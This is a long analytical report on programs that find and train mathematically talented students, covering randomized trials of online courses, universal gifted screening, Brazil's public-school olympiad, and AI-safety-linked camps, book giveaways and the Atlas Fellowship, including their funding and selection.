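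The calculation rests on three assumptions. The first is that the lottery was fair, which it was. The second is that winning a place did not lead anyone to do less of the course, which is safe because the losers had no access to it. The third, that winning affected exam scores only through the months of activity AoPS recorded, is less certain because the records mostly track homework. A student who attended the live classes but handed in nothing would count as inactive despite learning something. Winners may also have felt more obliged to turn up for the exam. Either effect would make a recorded month look more valuable than it was.

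The weakest assumption is that every month is worth the same. The average winner did one month and gained 0.165 standard deviations, and the 0.66 comes from multiplying that gain by four. If only the 15 percent who finished learned anything useful, they gained an average of 0.165 / 0.15 = 1.1 standard deviations. If most of the benefit came in the first few weeks, finishing was worth less than 0.66. Even if the assumption is correct, the estimate could be off by chance, with a range from about 0.2 to 1.1.

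The 0.66 also describes students who chose to keep working. The others may have left because they were getting little out of it, so an organizer can't use the figure to predict what they would gain if persuaded to stay.

### Capitals, countries and the IMO

Agarwal and Gaule expected the course to help most where students had the fewest other chances to train. Their estimates point the other way.

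| Students compared | Effect in the first group | Effect in the second group | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living in the capital / elsewhere | 0.269 | 0.048 | 0.172 |
| Country with stronger / weaker IMO results | 0.196 | 0.093 | 0.521 |
| Above / below the median on the selection test | 0.254 | 0.006 | 0.097 |

None of these differences is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the course worked equally well in capitals and elsewhere, a gap at least as large as the one in the first row would turn up in about 17 of every 100 such trials. The true gap could plausibly range from 0.54 in favor of the capitals to 0.10 in favor of everywhere else. The gain of 0.269 in capitals is significant on its own and the gain of 0.048 elsewhere isn't, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the course works only in capitals. The study's introduction lists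 larger gains in capital cities among the main findings, which is close to making this mistake. The trial provides no evidence that free online courses narrow the gap between well-placed and badly placed students, and it is too small to show that they widen it.

Of the 620 students, 39 went on to the next IMO, about 22 from the book group and 17 from the course group, so the course didn't get more students onto national teams. At the IMO, the students who had been offered the course averaged 2.8 points more than the book group's 6.0 on the combinatorics problems, and did no better on the other problems. We should expect this pattern if the course worked. But 2.8 points each for 17 students equals only about seven complete solutions, so a few students doing unusually well on the day could explain much of the difference.

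In a later version, dated 2026 and released through the University of Bristol, Agarwal and Gaule use the same sample and report the same two main estimates. Its abstract says that background explains about 0.09 of the variation in engagement instead of 0.10, but both figures are rounded from 0.086. The new version also cites more research, including an experiment in which Indian schools supervised students' use of the Khan Academy learning website.

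Since so little predicts which students will persist, Agarwal and Gaule suggest giving many of them a low-cost start and then investing in those who keep going. A trial in India has tested a similar approach with much younger and poorer children.

### Tamil Nadu: starting from every student's marks

Fewer than 5 percent of the students at India's elite Institutes of Technology are thought to come from government schools. For *Identifying and Nurturing Math Talent* (2025), Adajar, Duflo and colleagues looked for mathematical talent in government schools in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. They began with the exam marks of all 112,630 seventh graders at 3,494 schools in ten districts, most of them rural.

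The researchers gave 9,709 promising children a booklet containing the first chapter of an AoPS textbook. Teachers had recommended about a quarter of these children, and the rest had good marks. A month later the children took an online quiz, and about 70 percent cheated on it. The researchers then chose 2,490 children for the trial, using different mixtures of exam marks, work on the booklet, quiz results and a measure of perseverance.

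Two thirds of the students selected in Tamil Nadu were girls. About 65 percent had fathers who worked for daily wages, compared with 78 percent of all the seventh graders on the original list, so the selection still somewhat favored the better-off. AoPS supplied the course in both trials, but the students were very different because the other search began with olympiad results, while the Tamil Nadu search began with a list of everybody in the grade.

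At two thirds of the schools, selected at random, the chosen children got a tablet with internet access and AoPS's self-paced prealgebra course, which is meant for American students with a much stronger background. About 20 percent completed it successfully. To do so, they had to open at least 80 percent of the material, pass at least 90 percent of the quizzes and solve at least 60 percent of the challenge problems they looked at. One student attempted 8,098 quiz questions, got fewer than half right, and eventually passed all 36 topics.

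The booklet was the best way to choose students. Of the children selected only on exam marks, 11.5 percent completed the course, compared with 28.3 percent of those selected only on their work with the booklet. A child who works through a sample chapter alone will probably work through more chapters alone. Such screening only partly solves the problem of persistence. The 44-country trial also used sample classes to screen out uninterested students, and half of the rest still gave up almost at once.

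Tutoring seemed to lower the completion rate, which was 28.5 percent among children without a tutor, 17.4 percent with a weekly individual session and 10.5 percent with weekly group sessions. The researchers had assigned tutors to schools at random, so the difference can't be explained by weaker students getting more help. Adajar and colleagues call the result a puzzle. Perhaps children with a tutor waited for the next session instead of working by themselves.

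Completion rates show that some of these children could handle the course, but they don't measure how much the children improved at mathematics, so the researchers gave a hard problem-solving exam at schools with and without the program. Children at schools with the program solved 0.13 more problems than the average of 2.17 at the other schools, a difference that could be chance. Leaving out the 13 percent who cheated raises the difference to 0.20, which is statistically significant, but may make the groups less comparable because cheating was slightly more common among children with the course. The gains are about 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations, both smaller than in the 44-country trial. The exam was also much too hard, with an average score of 11 percent, which made any gain difficult to detect.

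Girls completed the course a little more often than boys, 22 percent to 17 percent, but did worse on the hard exam. Among children whose fathers had finished twelfth grade, 28 percent completed the course, compared with 19 percent of those whose fathers had left school by fifth grade. So family background still mattered after the researchers had found the children and given them the equipment.

In the next phase, the researchers are selecting 600 students for several years of further courses. That is a better test of whether such a search can produce scientists, since nobody expected one semester of prealgebra to produce them.

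### Florida: testing every child

A large school district in Florida had a similar problem with its gifted program. Children needed an IQ of at least 130 to get in, or 116 if they were still learning English or qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches. But the district normally tested only children whom a parent or teacher had referred. In the early 2000s, 60 percent of the district's students were Black or Hispanic, but only 28 percent of the third graders in the gifted program were.

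In spring 2005 the district began giving every second grader a short nonverbal reasoning test. High scorers automatically qualified for referral to a full IQ test, and admission standards stayed the same. Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, compared roughly 40,000 third graders from the two years before the change with 38,000 from the two years after.

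| Third graders in the gifted program | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Poorer students and English learners | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Hispanic students | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Black students | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| White students | 5.8% | 7.6% |

Some of this increase would have happened anyway. After allowing for existing trends, Card and Giuliano attribute to screening 1.5 percentage points of the overall increase and 2.5 points of the increase among poorer students and English learners. For White students, the adjusted increase is small and could be zero.

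Among poorer students and English learners, the extra children found through screening had the same average IQ as those whom teachers and parents would have referred anyway, and a fifth of the extra children scored 130 or more. Their marks in reading and mathematics were lower, however. Teachers and parents seem to have been looking for children who did well at school, which isn't quite what the program was supposed to select for.

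Girls made up an estimated 56 percent of the newly identified children and 45 percent of the others. Card and Giuliano conclude that the old system overlooked girls too, but the difference is smaller than its standard error, so this part of their conclusion is weak.

This was not a randomized trial, and it covers one district. But the gifted share in comparable Florida schools hardly changed during those years, and the district's increase disappeared after it cut funding for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010. By 2011 its share of gifted third graders was back to where it had started, so adults had apparently not learned from five years of screening how to find these children without the test.

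The study measures who got into the program, not what they learned there, so it can't show whether any of the newly identified children later became strong at mathematics.

### Brazil: a contest in nearly every public school

Brazil finds contestants through an olympiad for public schools that reaches 99.9 percent of the country's municipalities. The olympiad began in 2005 under IMPA, a national institute for mathematics research. Moreira (2017) reports in *Recognizing Performance* that 89 percent of eligible schools take part.

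In Brazil, teachers give and mark the first round at school, and each school sends its top 5 percent to the second, which about 800,000 students take each year. This means that even a weak school's best students get a second test. The AIME also invited the top 5 percent of AMC 12 contestants, but they were chosen from the whole contest, so many schools had nobody who qualified. In the years that Moreira studied, about 2,300 Brazilian students won medals, which came with a scholarship, training and a mathematics professor as an adviser. Another 30,000 or so got an honorable mention, which is only a certificate.

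Moreira measured the effect of that certificate by comparing students who barely got one with students who barely missed it. The organizers never tell the losers their scores, so nobody in the second group knew how close they had come. The certificate made winners 27 percent more likely to take part in the second round a year later. It also affected their classmates, who were about 5 percent more likely to take part and about 10 percent more likely to enter a selective college. Nearly all of the benefit went to classmates who were already strong students. (An article by IMPA says that classmates improved by about 20 percent, but the study's figure is that the effect on classmates was a fifth of the effect on winners.)

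These numbers measure the effect of winning an award, not the effect of the contest itself. In *Evaluating the Impact of the Brazilian Public School Math Olympics*, Biondi, Vasconcellos and Menezes-Filho studied the contest's effect by comparing the mathematics results of participating schools with those of similar schools that stayed out. Their data covered 22,703 schools, according to the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. They found that the olympiad raised ninth graders' scores, especially at schools that entered repeatedly and among the better students. But schools that enter every year may have more energetic teachers, which this method can't fully account for.

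Poor students do win medals in the contest. IMPA's *Article reveals the hidden talents of OBMEP* counts 1,288 medals over seven years for students whose families received Bolsa Família, the national welfare benefit. One of them, Rodrigo Gonçalves do Nascimento, was honored six times. After leaving school, he had to put off university and work 12-hour days at a small market to support his family. By contrast, Pesquisa FAPESP describes a student who used a silver medal to get one of the places that UNICAMP, a leading public university, reserves for medalists. He did this entirely online, without traveling to an entrance exam.

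### Free places at BEAM and the African Olympiad Academy

BEAM (Bridge to Enter Advanced Mathematics) offers free summer classes to American middle-school students from low-income families and helps them find further programs. Students start several years before most olympiad students peak, so they have time for more training.

The African Olympiad Academy, a boarding school in Kigali, Rwanda, goes further by providing an entire secondary education that combines British A-levels with olympiad training. According to the African Olympiad Academy (2026), its first class in 2025 had 30 students from eight countries, half of them girls and all fully funded. Less than a year later, 15 of the 30 competed at the IMO with four students from its bridge program, and together they earned five honorable mentions. Rwanda, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda had their highest team scores ever.

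In its press release, the school calls itself one of the driving forces behind these results, and it may be. But it set out to enroll the best young mathematicians on the continent, and some of them would surely have made their national teams without attending. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell from these figures how much the school added. Comparing its students with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a fairer test, though with classes of 30 a clear answer would take many years.

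### Which stage each attempt changes

| Attempt | When it reaches students | Selection stage it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 44-country trial | Secondary school | Training |
| Tamil Nadu trial | Grade 7 | Hearing of the opportunity, training |
| Florida screening | Grade 2 | Entering |
| Brazil's public-school olympiad | Grades 6 to 12 | Hearing of the contest, entering; training for medalists |
| BEAM | Middle school | Training, hearing of later programs |
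| African Olympiad Academy | Secondary school | Training, accepting a place |

Florida's screening changed only how children entered the selection process. They no longer needed an adult to nominate them, and the admission standard stayed the same. The African Olympiad Academy affects whether students can accept a place, because those whose families can't pay for boarding school can still attend.

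The 44-country trial changed only training, so its participants still reflected the earlier stages, with a small share of girls and a large share of graduate parents. A camp that advertises through olympiad organizations should expect much the same applicants, even if it is free. To reach children like those in Tamil Nadu, it would have to recruit from a list that includes them, and probably years earlier. It is not yet known whether that would eventually put more of them on olympiad teams, because the Florida study ends at third grade and the Tamil Nadu students are still at school.

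## SPARC and ESPR: free summer camps for mathematically gifted teenagers

SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, is a free camp in California for about 30 high school students a year. ESPR, the European Summer Program on Rationality, grew out of SPARC and is a camp of about the same size in England. Both look for teenagers who are very good at mathematics, but spend much of the time on other things, such as judging probabilities, noticing biases and deciding what to work on.

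### How the camps began

SPARC has run every year since 2012, according to its 2026 funding request on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. It began among people connected to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches workshops on clearer thinking. A former student's post on the web forum LessWrong, *SPARC applications are now live*, says the camp was originally meant to get math students interested in effective altruism and AI alignment. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend. The post adds that SPARC's focus has since widened.

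In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, gave SPARC a three-year grant. The project summary, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016), lists IMO competitors as an example of the intended students. According to the summary, AI safety research would be "a primary consideration" when students discussed careers, although only two classes would deal specifically with AI's effects on society.

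In *SPARC*, a short set of slides, Christiano (2017) argues that the camp can identify high school students with a significant chance of becoming top researchers, and that more thoughtful researchers will make technology more beneficial. The prizes won by olympiad medallists are decent evidence for the first claim. The second is much harder to check, and it doesn't require any student to go into AI safety.

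Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, managed the program in 2016. The other main organizers were Anna Salamon of CFAR, Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an early AI safety group), and two academics, Jacob Steinhardt and Yan Zhang. Only Salamon was paid. Zhang now directs SPARC and is a mathematics professor at San Jose State University.

The European camp started in 2016 as EuroSPARC, an eight-day pilot with about 20 students and 10 instructors. It moved to the UK in 2017 under the name ESPR, and in 2019 a new organization in Prague, now called FABRIC, took it over. FABRIC also runs camps in Asia and a joint camp with SPARC that alternates between Europe and the United States, according to ESPR's *FAQ*. In 2023 FABRIC added the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR), which is more technical than ESPR.

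| 2026 camp | Place | Dates | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | California State University East Bay | July 22 – August 1 | High school students and first-year undergraduates, usually from grade 11 up |
| ESPR | Somerset, England | July 26 – August 5 | Ages 16 to 19 |
| PAIR | Somerset, England | August 22 – September 1 | Ages 16 to 21 |

Each camp has room for about 30 students. SPARC and ESPR overlapped in 2026, and FABRIC doesn't let anyone attend both ESPR and PAIR in the same summer, so a small group of well-connected students can't take all the places.

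### What students learn

In *Things SPARC*, Chen describes the camp from 2013 to 2015. Some classes were technical, such as one on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Others covered posture, or how to work out why you avoid exercise and fix the problem. In a class on expanding comfort zones, Chen learned to climb trees. Chen credited SPARC with about a quarter of the life skills they used regularly, but added a warning in 2018 that both the camp and their own views had changed a lot.

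AI safety is a more explicit part of the current program. SPARC's funding request lists "AI literacy (more safety oriented)" among its main topics, along with estimation, causal inference and agency, meaning the confidence to start things without being told to. The AI safety teachers have worked at MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, or at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. But a former Jane Street trader teaches a class on markets, and the guest speakers come from the payments company Stripe and the investment firm Citadel as well as from Anthropic. A student who arrives with no plans will therefore hear about several fields where employers recruit people like them, including AI safety.

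ESPR is less explicit about AI safety. Its sessions cover information theory, cryptography, game theory, communication, judgment under uncertainty and AI. Its home page also lists AI evaluation, the testing of what AI systems can do. At PAIR, students learn how current AI systems work and compare them with mathematical theories of the human mind. Neither camp's FAQ mentions AI safety by name, but that doesn't show how much students hear about it, because former students quoted in PAIR's *FAQs* say informal conversations and small group activities are a large part of the experience.

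### Applying, and how much contest results count

SPARC doesn't ask for grades, test scores or recommendation letters, according to Borderless' *SPARC*, a listing for prospective applicants. Students from any country fill in a written application, and the organizers briefly interview some of them. The organizers look for people who are curious, thoughtful about themselves or good at solving hard problems. Applicants can mention projects or awards they are proud of, and those with contest results presumably list them.

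PAIR applicants should have the basic programming skills to write a binary search, a standard way of finding an item in a sorted list, although FABRIC says a motivated student can learn enough in days. ESPR and PAIR share one application form.

Many SPARC and ESPR students have done very well in contests. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that many students selected for SPARC scored highly among American participants in national or international competitions. Chen mentions "many" students who attended both SPARC and the training camp for the US olympiad team. ESPR's past participants include IMO gold medallists, according to EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality*.

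In 2026, three of SPARC's roughly 30 students had competed at the IMO. A group of 30 ordinary teenagers would almost never include even one, so SPARC still draws heavily on the contest world. Some of the rest may have narrowly missed a national team, and others may never have entered a contest. SPARC doesn't report results below the IMO, or how many contestants applied and were turned down, so we can't tell whether the organizers favor contest results or whether it is mostly contestants who apply.

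The second explanation is plausible because of how students hear about the camps. The announcement *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* appeared on LessWrong and asked readers to apply or pass the link to someone eligible. Chen recommended SPARC on a blog that grew out of the olympiad world. *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)*, a resource page from Homerton College, Cambridge, suggests the camp because current Cambridge students who had attended recommended it. All of these reach teenagers who already read such sites or know someone who does. A strong student at a school without a math team could get into SPARC without any contest results, but probably won't hear of it.

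### Open Philanthropy's grants

For years the camps' main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It made these grants:

| Date | Camp | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | SPARC | $304,000 over two years |
| 2016 | EuroSPARC pilot | $120,000 |
| May 2017 | ESPR | $340,000 over two years |
| January 2018 | SPARC | $560,000 over two years |
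| About 2019 | ESPR | $510,000 over two years |
| Probably 2022 | ESPR | $4,715,000 |
| August 2022 | SPARC | $700,000 over two years |
| August 2024 | SPARC | $180,000 |

That is about $1.7 million for SPARC and $5.7 million for ESPR. The date of the largest grant is inferred from FABRIC's statement that extra resources let it run several camps a year from 2022.

Open Philanthropy's first grant to SPARC was partly meant to save the volunteers' time. It paid half the salary of a logistics manager, and for travel and events for former students. Open Philanthropy admitted that SPARC's impact was hard to assess, since the camp was only a few years old and its students were still in school. It based its decision on its good opinion of the instructors, conversations with people who knew the camp, and the students' obvious talent. It hoped SPARC would make some of the most mathematically talented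 young Americans more interested in effective altruism, and so in causes such as reducing the risks from advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* makes a similar argument for the European pilot, EuroSPARC. CFAR wanted to bring more people into work on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy thought CFAR had already had some success. Open Philanthropy believed EuroSPARC probably wouldn't happen without the money, and made the grant despite finding CFAR's management below its usual standard.

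The later explanations are shorter but similar. The funder expected ESPR to direct participants toward problems it considered important, according to *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality* (2017), a notice from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* (2022) mentions the hope that students would take up ideas related to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major priority. Open Philanthropy categorized the $4.7 million grant as community building for people who work to reduce global catastrophic risks. That grant also paid for a London residency for former students.

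None of these explanations includes the goal of finding students whom the contests had missed. The funder wanted exceptional teenagers and was satisfied that the camps had them. The camps weren't funded to pursue that other goal, which explains why nobody asked them to count how many of their students came from poor families, and it would be unfair to criticize them for failing at it.

The grants were also large for the number of students. FABRIC has almost 400 alumni, so Open Philanthropy's grants to ESPR come to about $14,000 per alumnus. SPARC's 2026 budget is at most $5,000 per student. This comparison is rough, since the ESPR money also paid for the residency and for support to former students, and FABRIC may have had other income.

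Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* (2024) calls the last payment an "exit grant" but doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy was ending its support. SPARC, now an independent nonprofit, says it costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year to run. It has $120,000 from quantitative trading firms but doesn't want them to be its only sponsors. Its request on Manifund is for extra money for students' projects. ESPR now relies on a grant from Carina Initiatives.

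A trading firm has its own reasons to support gifted 17-year-olds, since it may want to hire them in five years. That needn't affect what SPARC teaches, and the camp also had corporate sponsors before 2016. But a funder who wants more AI safety researchers could reasonably disagree with one who wants more traders about whether a given summer was a success.

### What a free place doesn't pay for

Tuition, food and lodging are free, which removes a financial barrier. Charging students the full cost of running SPARC would mean a fee of roughly $3,300 to $5,000 each. SPARC helps students who need it with travel, ESPR offers travel scholarships, and PAIR can usually cover the whole journey. FABRIC staff also meet everyone under 18 at the airport, which may reassure parents whose child has never traveled alone.

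Students with summer jobs can still lose wages by attending. SPARC's 2026 dates included eight working days, so a student working full-time at $15 an hour would have lost about $960. The camps' public pages don't mention any payment for lost wages. A ten-day camp is easier to fit around a job than a five-week one, but some employers won't hold a job open for ten days.

Language is also a barrier. Contestants can solve IMO problems in their own language, but SPARC's classes are small and based on discussion, and much of what students value at the FABRIC camps is conversation. Mathcamp, a longer North American camp taught entirely in English, warns applicants that a language barrier will leave them "exhausted and frustrated". It doesn't require an English test, so students decide for themselves whether their English is good enough.

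Some admitted students also need a visa. SPARC promised decisions by April 15 for a camp that began on July 22, which gave these students 14 weeks to get one. FABRIC's camps in Asia may be an alternative for some students who can't enter Britain or the United States.

Spending on the camps also comes too late to replace earlier training. SPARC usually takes students from grade 11 up, and ESPR takes nobody under 16. By then the girls' share of top AMC scorers has fallen, and many students have gone through school without seeing a contest problem. Such students can apply to SPARC through its open application, but they compete with people who have spent years on hard mathematics and won awards for it.

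Neither SPARC nor ESPR seems to have published data on its students' gender, nationality or family income for any year. ESPR says its alumni come from all over the world, but a mostly British group could also fit that description. Mathcamp reports that 10 to 15 percent of its students come from outside the United States and Canada.

Contest results give only a rough idea of the missing figures. If SPARC picked 30 students at random from Americans who scored 100 or more on the AMC 12 in 2007, about six would be girls. If it picked them from recent IMO contestants, three or four would be. SPARC may well admit more girls than this, since the organizers choose every student individually and needn't follow the contest rankings.

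### A novel for every contestant

In the clearest attempt to recruit from olympiads, Mikhail Yagudin asked in 2019 for $28,000 to give printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to contestants at that year's EGMO in Kyiv and the 2020 IMO in Saint Petersburg. The book is a very long piece of fan fiction in which Harry uses the methods of science to investigate magic. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of the first people to work on AI safety.

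Oliver Habryka argued for the grant in *April 2019* (2019), the Long-Term Future Fund's account of its recommendations for that round. The fund's managers recommended the grant, but a private donor paid for it before the charity that handled the fund's money had decided.

Habryka's first argument was that a substantial number of the leading people in the community around the fund had joined after reading the book. Habryka also thought that olympiads select strongly for intelligence and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. Contestants are also young enough that a book could still affect which university they choose and what they do afterward. Habryka had met students from the olympiad world at SPARC events and found them ambitious, altruistic and eager to improve their thinking. The weakest part of the case was the team, whom Habryka didn't know.

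The observation about readers is weaker evidence than it seems. Leading people in a community may often mention a book because everyone there reads it, and the observation leaves out the thousands of readers who enjoyed the book but never joined the community. Estimating the effect of a free copy would require comparing what happened to contestants who got one with what happened to similar contestants who didn't.

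One of several critics on an online forum argued that people who do well at an international olympiad hardly need lessons in reasoning. Habryka replied that such students did lack the skills in the book, which SPARC had tried to teach them. This is believable, since solving geometry problems gives little practice in making life decisions.

The same critic asked why contestants should get a novel that barely mentions effective altruism, at up to $43 a set, when there were cheaper books and free talks on the subject. Habryka answered that it would be wrong to try to persuade school students to join a community, and that the aim was to help them think. The novel was also a practical choice, because the olympiads' organizers had read it and were happy to hand it out as a prize. They probably wouldn't have done the same for a book that looked like advocacy. Both points are reasonable, but they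 conflict somewhat with the argument that the book had brought so many people into the community.

Someone also asked why the money should go to mathematics contestants and not to young scientists or engineers. Habryka thought mathematical skill was a better sign of general intelligence and more relevant to AI alignment. SPARC and ESPR were another reason to spend more on mathematics contestants, because the camps gave those who were interested somewhere to go next, and other contests had nothing similar.

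In one respect the plan reached a broader group than the camps do. Contestants didn't have to apply or have heard of anything beforehand, and someone from a country with no medals would get the same book as a gold medallist. The application projected about 200 recipients at EGMO and 450 at the IMO. If a tenth of the IMO recipients were girls, including EGMO would have raised girls' share of the books from 10 percent to nearly 40 percent. But every recipient had already been identified by a national olympiad.

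The pandemic forced the 2020 IMO online. Nobody seems to have published how many contestants received the book, or what became of them.

### Books without a next step

A separate Russian project has sent the same novel to far more people. Samin (2025), in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners who've received HPMOR*, reports having contact details for 1,500 winners of Russian and international olympiads in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences. More than 60 had won medals at the IMO or its computing equivalent. The winners had asked for the books, and some also received nonfiction about AI risk or other threats to humanity.

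There was almost no follow-up, because Mikhail Samin had no time for it and found that other Russian speakers in effective altruism were busy too. Someone emailed a few of the recipients who were still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship program, and a couple of them became fellows. That is too few to conclude much about the book, but it suggests that some of these students would respond if someone wrote to them.

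Two IMO medallists commented on the project. One, who had come to AI safety partly through the novel, thought the plan extremely reasonable. The other doubted that olympiad medallists were an especially useful audience and saw no value in sending them the book.

Apart from the camps and Samin's appeal, there seems to have been little AI safety outreach aimed at olympiad students in 2025 and 2026. AI companies also want these students. In its job notice *Research Scientist / Research Engineer, Early Career Cohort*, OpenAI strongly encourages applications from people who have done well at the IMO, EGMO or similar contests. This is ordinary recruitment, and the notice doesn't reserve the jobs for safety work. Applicants also need permission to work in the United States, which rules out many contestants whose results would qualify them.

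## The Atlas Fellowship and university scholarships

The Atlas Fellowship was a camp much like SPARC, with a large cash award, and it advertised for applicants worldwide. A couple of the Russian prizewinners became fellows after someone emailed them. The program lasted less than two years. Other programs from the same period paid for university degrees or gave long-term support, and considered nationality, olympiad medals or family finances.

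### A camp with $50,000 attached

Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a third founder announced the fellowship in April 2022. In their LessWrong post, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, they promised about 100 high school students $50,000 each and a free summer program. By that July, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund had each given Atlas $5 million, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. The Future Fund's money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022.

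Atlas offered much less money in its second year.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Award for each fellow | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Fellows planned | about 100 | up to 100 |
| Award for each finalist | $1,000 and five books | $1,000 and one book |
| Finalists planned | 500 | up to 100 |

Atlas doesn't seem to have explained the cut, but it had just lost one of its two main funders. The other, Open Philanthropy, continued its support, giving $1.8 million in December 2022 and another $2 million in a grant announced later.

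The first year had 111 fellows from 18 countries, according to Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023). Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a profile of the nonprofit, gives 106 students at five programs, four in Berkeley and one in the UK. Lumiere Education, a company that runs programs for high school students, says that over 7,000 people applied and 128 were selected, an acceptance rate of 1.8 percent. Atlas seems never to have published its own count of applicants, and Lumiere's 128 doesn't match Atlas's 111 fellows, unless some of the students selected didn't attend.

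Atlas had received $10 million by July 2022, or about $90,000 per fellow, although it may not have spent all the money that year.

### Puzzles as well as medals

According to an outreach guide from Atlas Fellowship (2022), the application had three stages: a form that took less than an hour, three to five hours of written questions, and an interview.

One puzzle on the website was about genes. Aisha studies Brett's genes, Brett studies Carmen's and Carmen studies Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius don't, and nobody knows whether Carmen does. Is anyone with the gene studying someone without it? The answer is yes. If Carmen has the gene, Carmen is studying Darius, who doesn't. If Carmen doesn't have it, Brett is studying Carmen. Solving this takes some patience but no olympiad training, whereas many AMC problems are much easier for someone who has learned the right technique.

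Other questions had no correct answer. Applicants in 2022 had to predict the number of people in the year 3000, and one gave an upper estimate of 50 quintillion, which included people whose brains had been uploaded to computers. Applicants also had to analyze an essay about the risks of AI. One fellow later argued that this exercise was valuable in itself, because the chance of winning $50,000 made students read the essay carefully.

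Contest results still helped applicants to the Atlas Fellowship, which listed olympiad medals, wins in other competitions, original research and an SAT score of at least 1500 out of 1600 as signs of ability. But it encouraged students from "nontraditional" backgrounds to apply, and told them that anyone who could solve the problems in the application would do well. An untrained student who heard of Atlas therefore had a much better chance of success there than at an olympiad.

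### How students heard of it

The LessWrong announcement appeared only a week before the April 10 deadline, which Atlas then extended to April 17. Students who didn't read the forum needed to hear about the program quickly from someone else.

*Atlas Fellowship*, an article from the Perse School, a fee-paying school in Cambridge, England, reports that Atlas selected four of the school's students in 2022. All four had heard of the program from teachers. Three heard of it from the assistant director of studies, and the fourth from a languages teacher after taking part in the UK Linguistics Olympiad. One of the four was already considering American universities and liked the idea of a scholarship and a trip to California.

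The article mentions a scholarship of "up to $50,000" for Atlas fellows but doesn't give the amount that each of the four students received, so they did not necessarily win $200,000 in total. If all four attended, one school had about one in 28 of the places worldwide. The students may well have deserved them, but thousands of schools had no teacher who knew about Atlas, and some of their students might have done just as well on the puzzles.

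To spread the word, Atlas paid $500 to anyone who nominated a student it later selected, provided the student hadn't already applied. A nomination didn't affect the student's chances. The payment rewarded people for finding likely winners, even if those students would have heard about Atlas anyway. At an acceptance rate of 1.8 percent, nominating a typical applicant was worth $9 on average, while nominating a student with a one in five chance was worth $100. The people who know such strong candidates are often olympiad coaches or teachers at selective schools.

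The number of countries also suggests that an open application alone doesn't reach very widely. Atlas had about six fellows per country in 2022. The Global Talent Fund, which gives university scholarships mainly to olympiad medallists, has had 77 scholars from 32 countries, or between two and three per country. Its scholars are more spread out partly because each country can send only a few contestants to an olympiad, and because the fund's British awards are for students from overseas. Atlas had no such limits, so many of its fellows could come from countries where many people had heard of it.

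### The questions of early 2023

In early 2023, a student whom Atlas had rejected posted a list of questions on an effective altruism forum. The student had attended SPARC and was friends with many Atlas fellows. The student asked why high school students needed $50,000 each when SPARC and ESPR already attracted talented teenagers for far less, what the fellows' family incomes were, and which countries they came from. The student also asked what Atlas was doing to find people whom others would have missed, if it recruited many of its fellows through olympiad communities.

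The student had heard from friends that many fellows' parents could already pay for college. Two fellows replied. One said Vollmer had polled the fellows on whether they would benefit from a scholarship covering all their college costs, and that between 50 and 60 had answered.

| Answer | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Parents were already paying for everything | 7 |
| Already had a full scholarship | 9 |
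| It would help their career or reduce their loans | 36 |

23 fellows said they could attend a better college if money weren't a concern. The student who had started the discussion objected that people had a reason to say yes if they thought Atlas might pay for their degree. The fellow replied that of the friends they had asked, 12 couldn't easily afford college and 5 could.

This is decent evidence that many fellows had a use for the money, but it doesn't show that they were poor. American universities can charge so much that a family with a good income still has to borrow. About half of the first-year fellows didn't answer, so the true share whose parents were paying for everything could be anywhere from 6 percent to about 60 percent.

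The second fellow, whose family could afford college, defended the award on different grounds. Children of rich parents don't necessarily have money to spend as they like, and this fellow's parents probably wouldn't have funded a gap year working abroad. The award could pay for one because it didn't have to be spent on tuition.

Another commenter argued that if the best students didn't need the money, Atlas had to offer more of it to interest them. This makes sense if Atlas wanted the most promising students regardless of background, but not if it wanted to find overlooked ones. Others thought such a large award would attract people mainly interested in the money. The student who asked the questions suspected that $5,000 with no conditions would have attracted just as many good applicants. Nobody had tested this, and the smaller award of 2023 wasn't much of a test because the program was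 better known by then.

A finalist from the first year criticized the application because, even without essays, applicants had to present their thinking in a style that would appeal to the staff, and students from elite schools had more practice at that. The finalist suggested awards of about $10,000 in the richest English-speaking countries and $20,000 in most of the rest of the world.

Atlas's leadership chose not to answer the post, partly because the post had shared private documents. Atlas's website later gave the number of countries. Atlas doesn't seem to have published anything about family income or how many fellows had no contest results.

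### Results and closure

Atlas surveyed its fellows anonymously right after the program and again several months later, with response rates above 80 percent. Fellows rated their satisfaction 9 out of 10 both times. The median fellow reported using everyday reasoning techniques, such as noticing their own confusion, about once a week, up from once a month before the program. One organizer thought the experience had been "fairly transformative" for about 30 percent of the fellows, or roughly 33 people.

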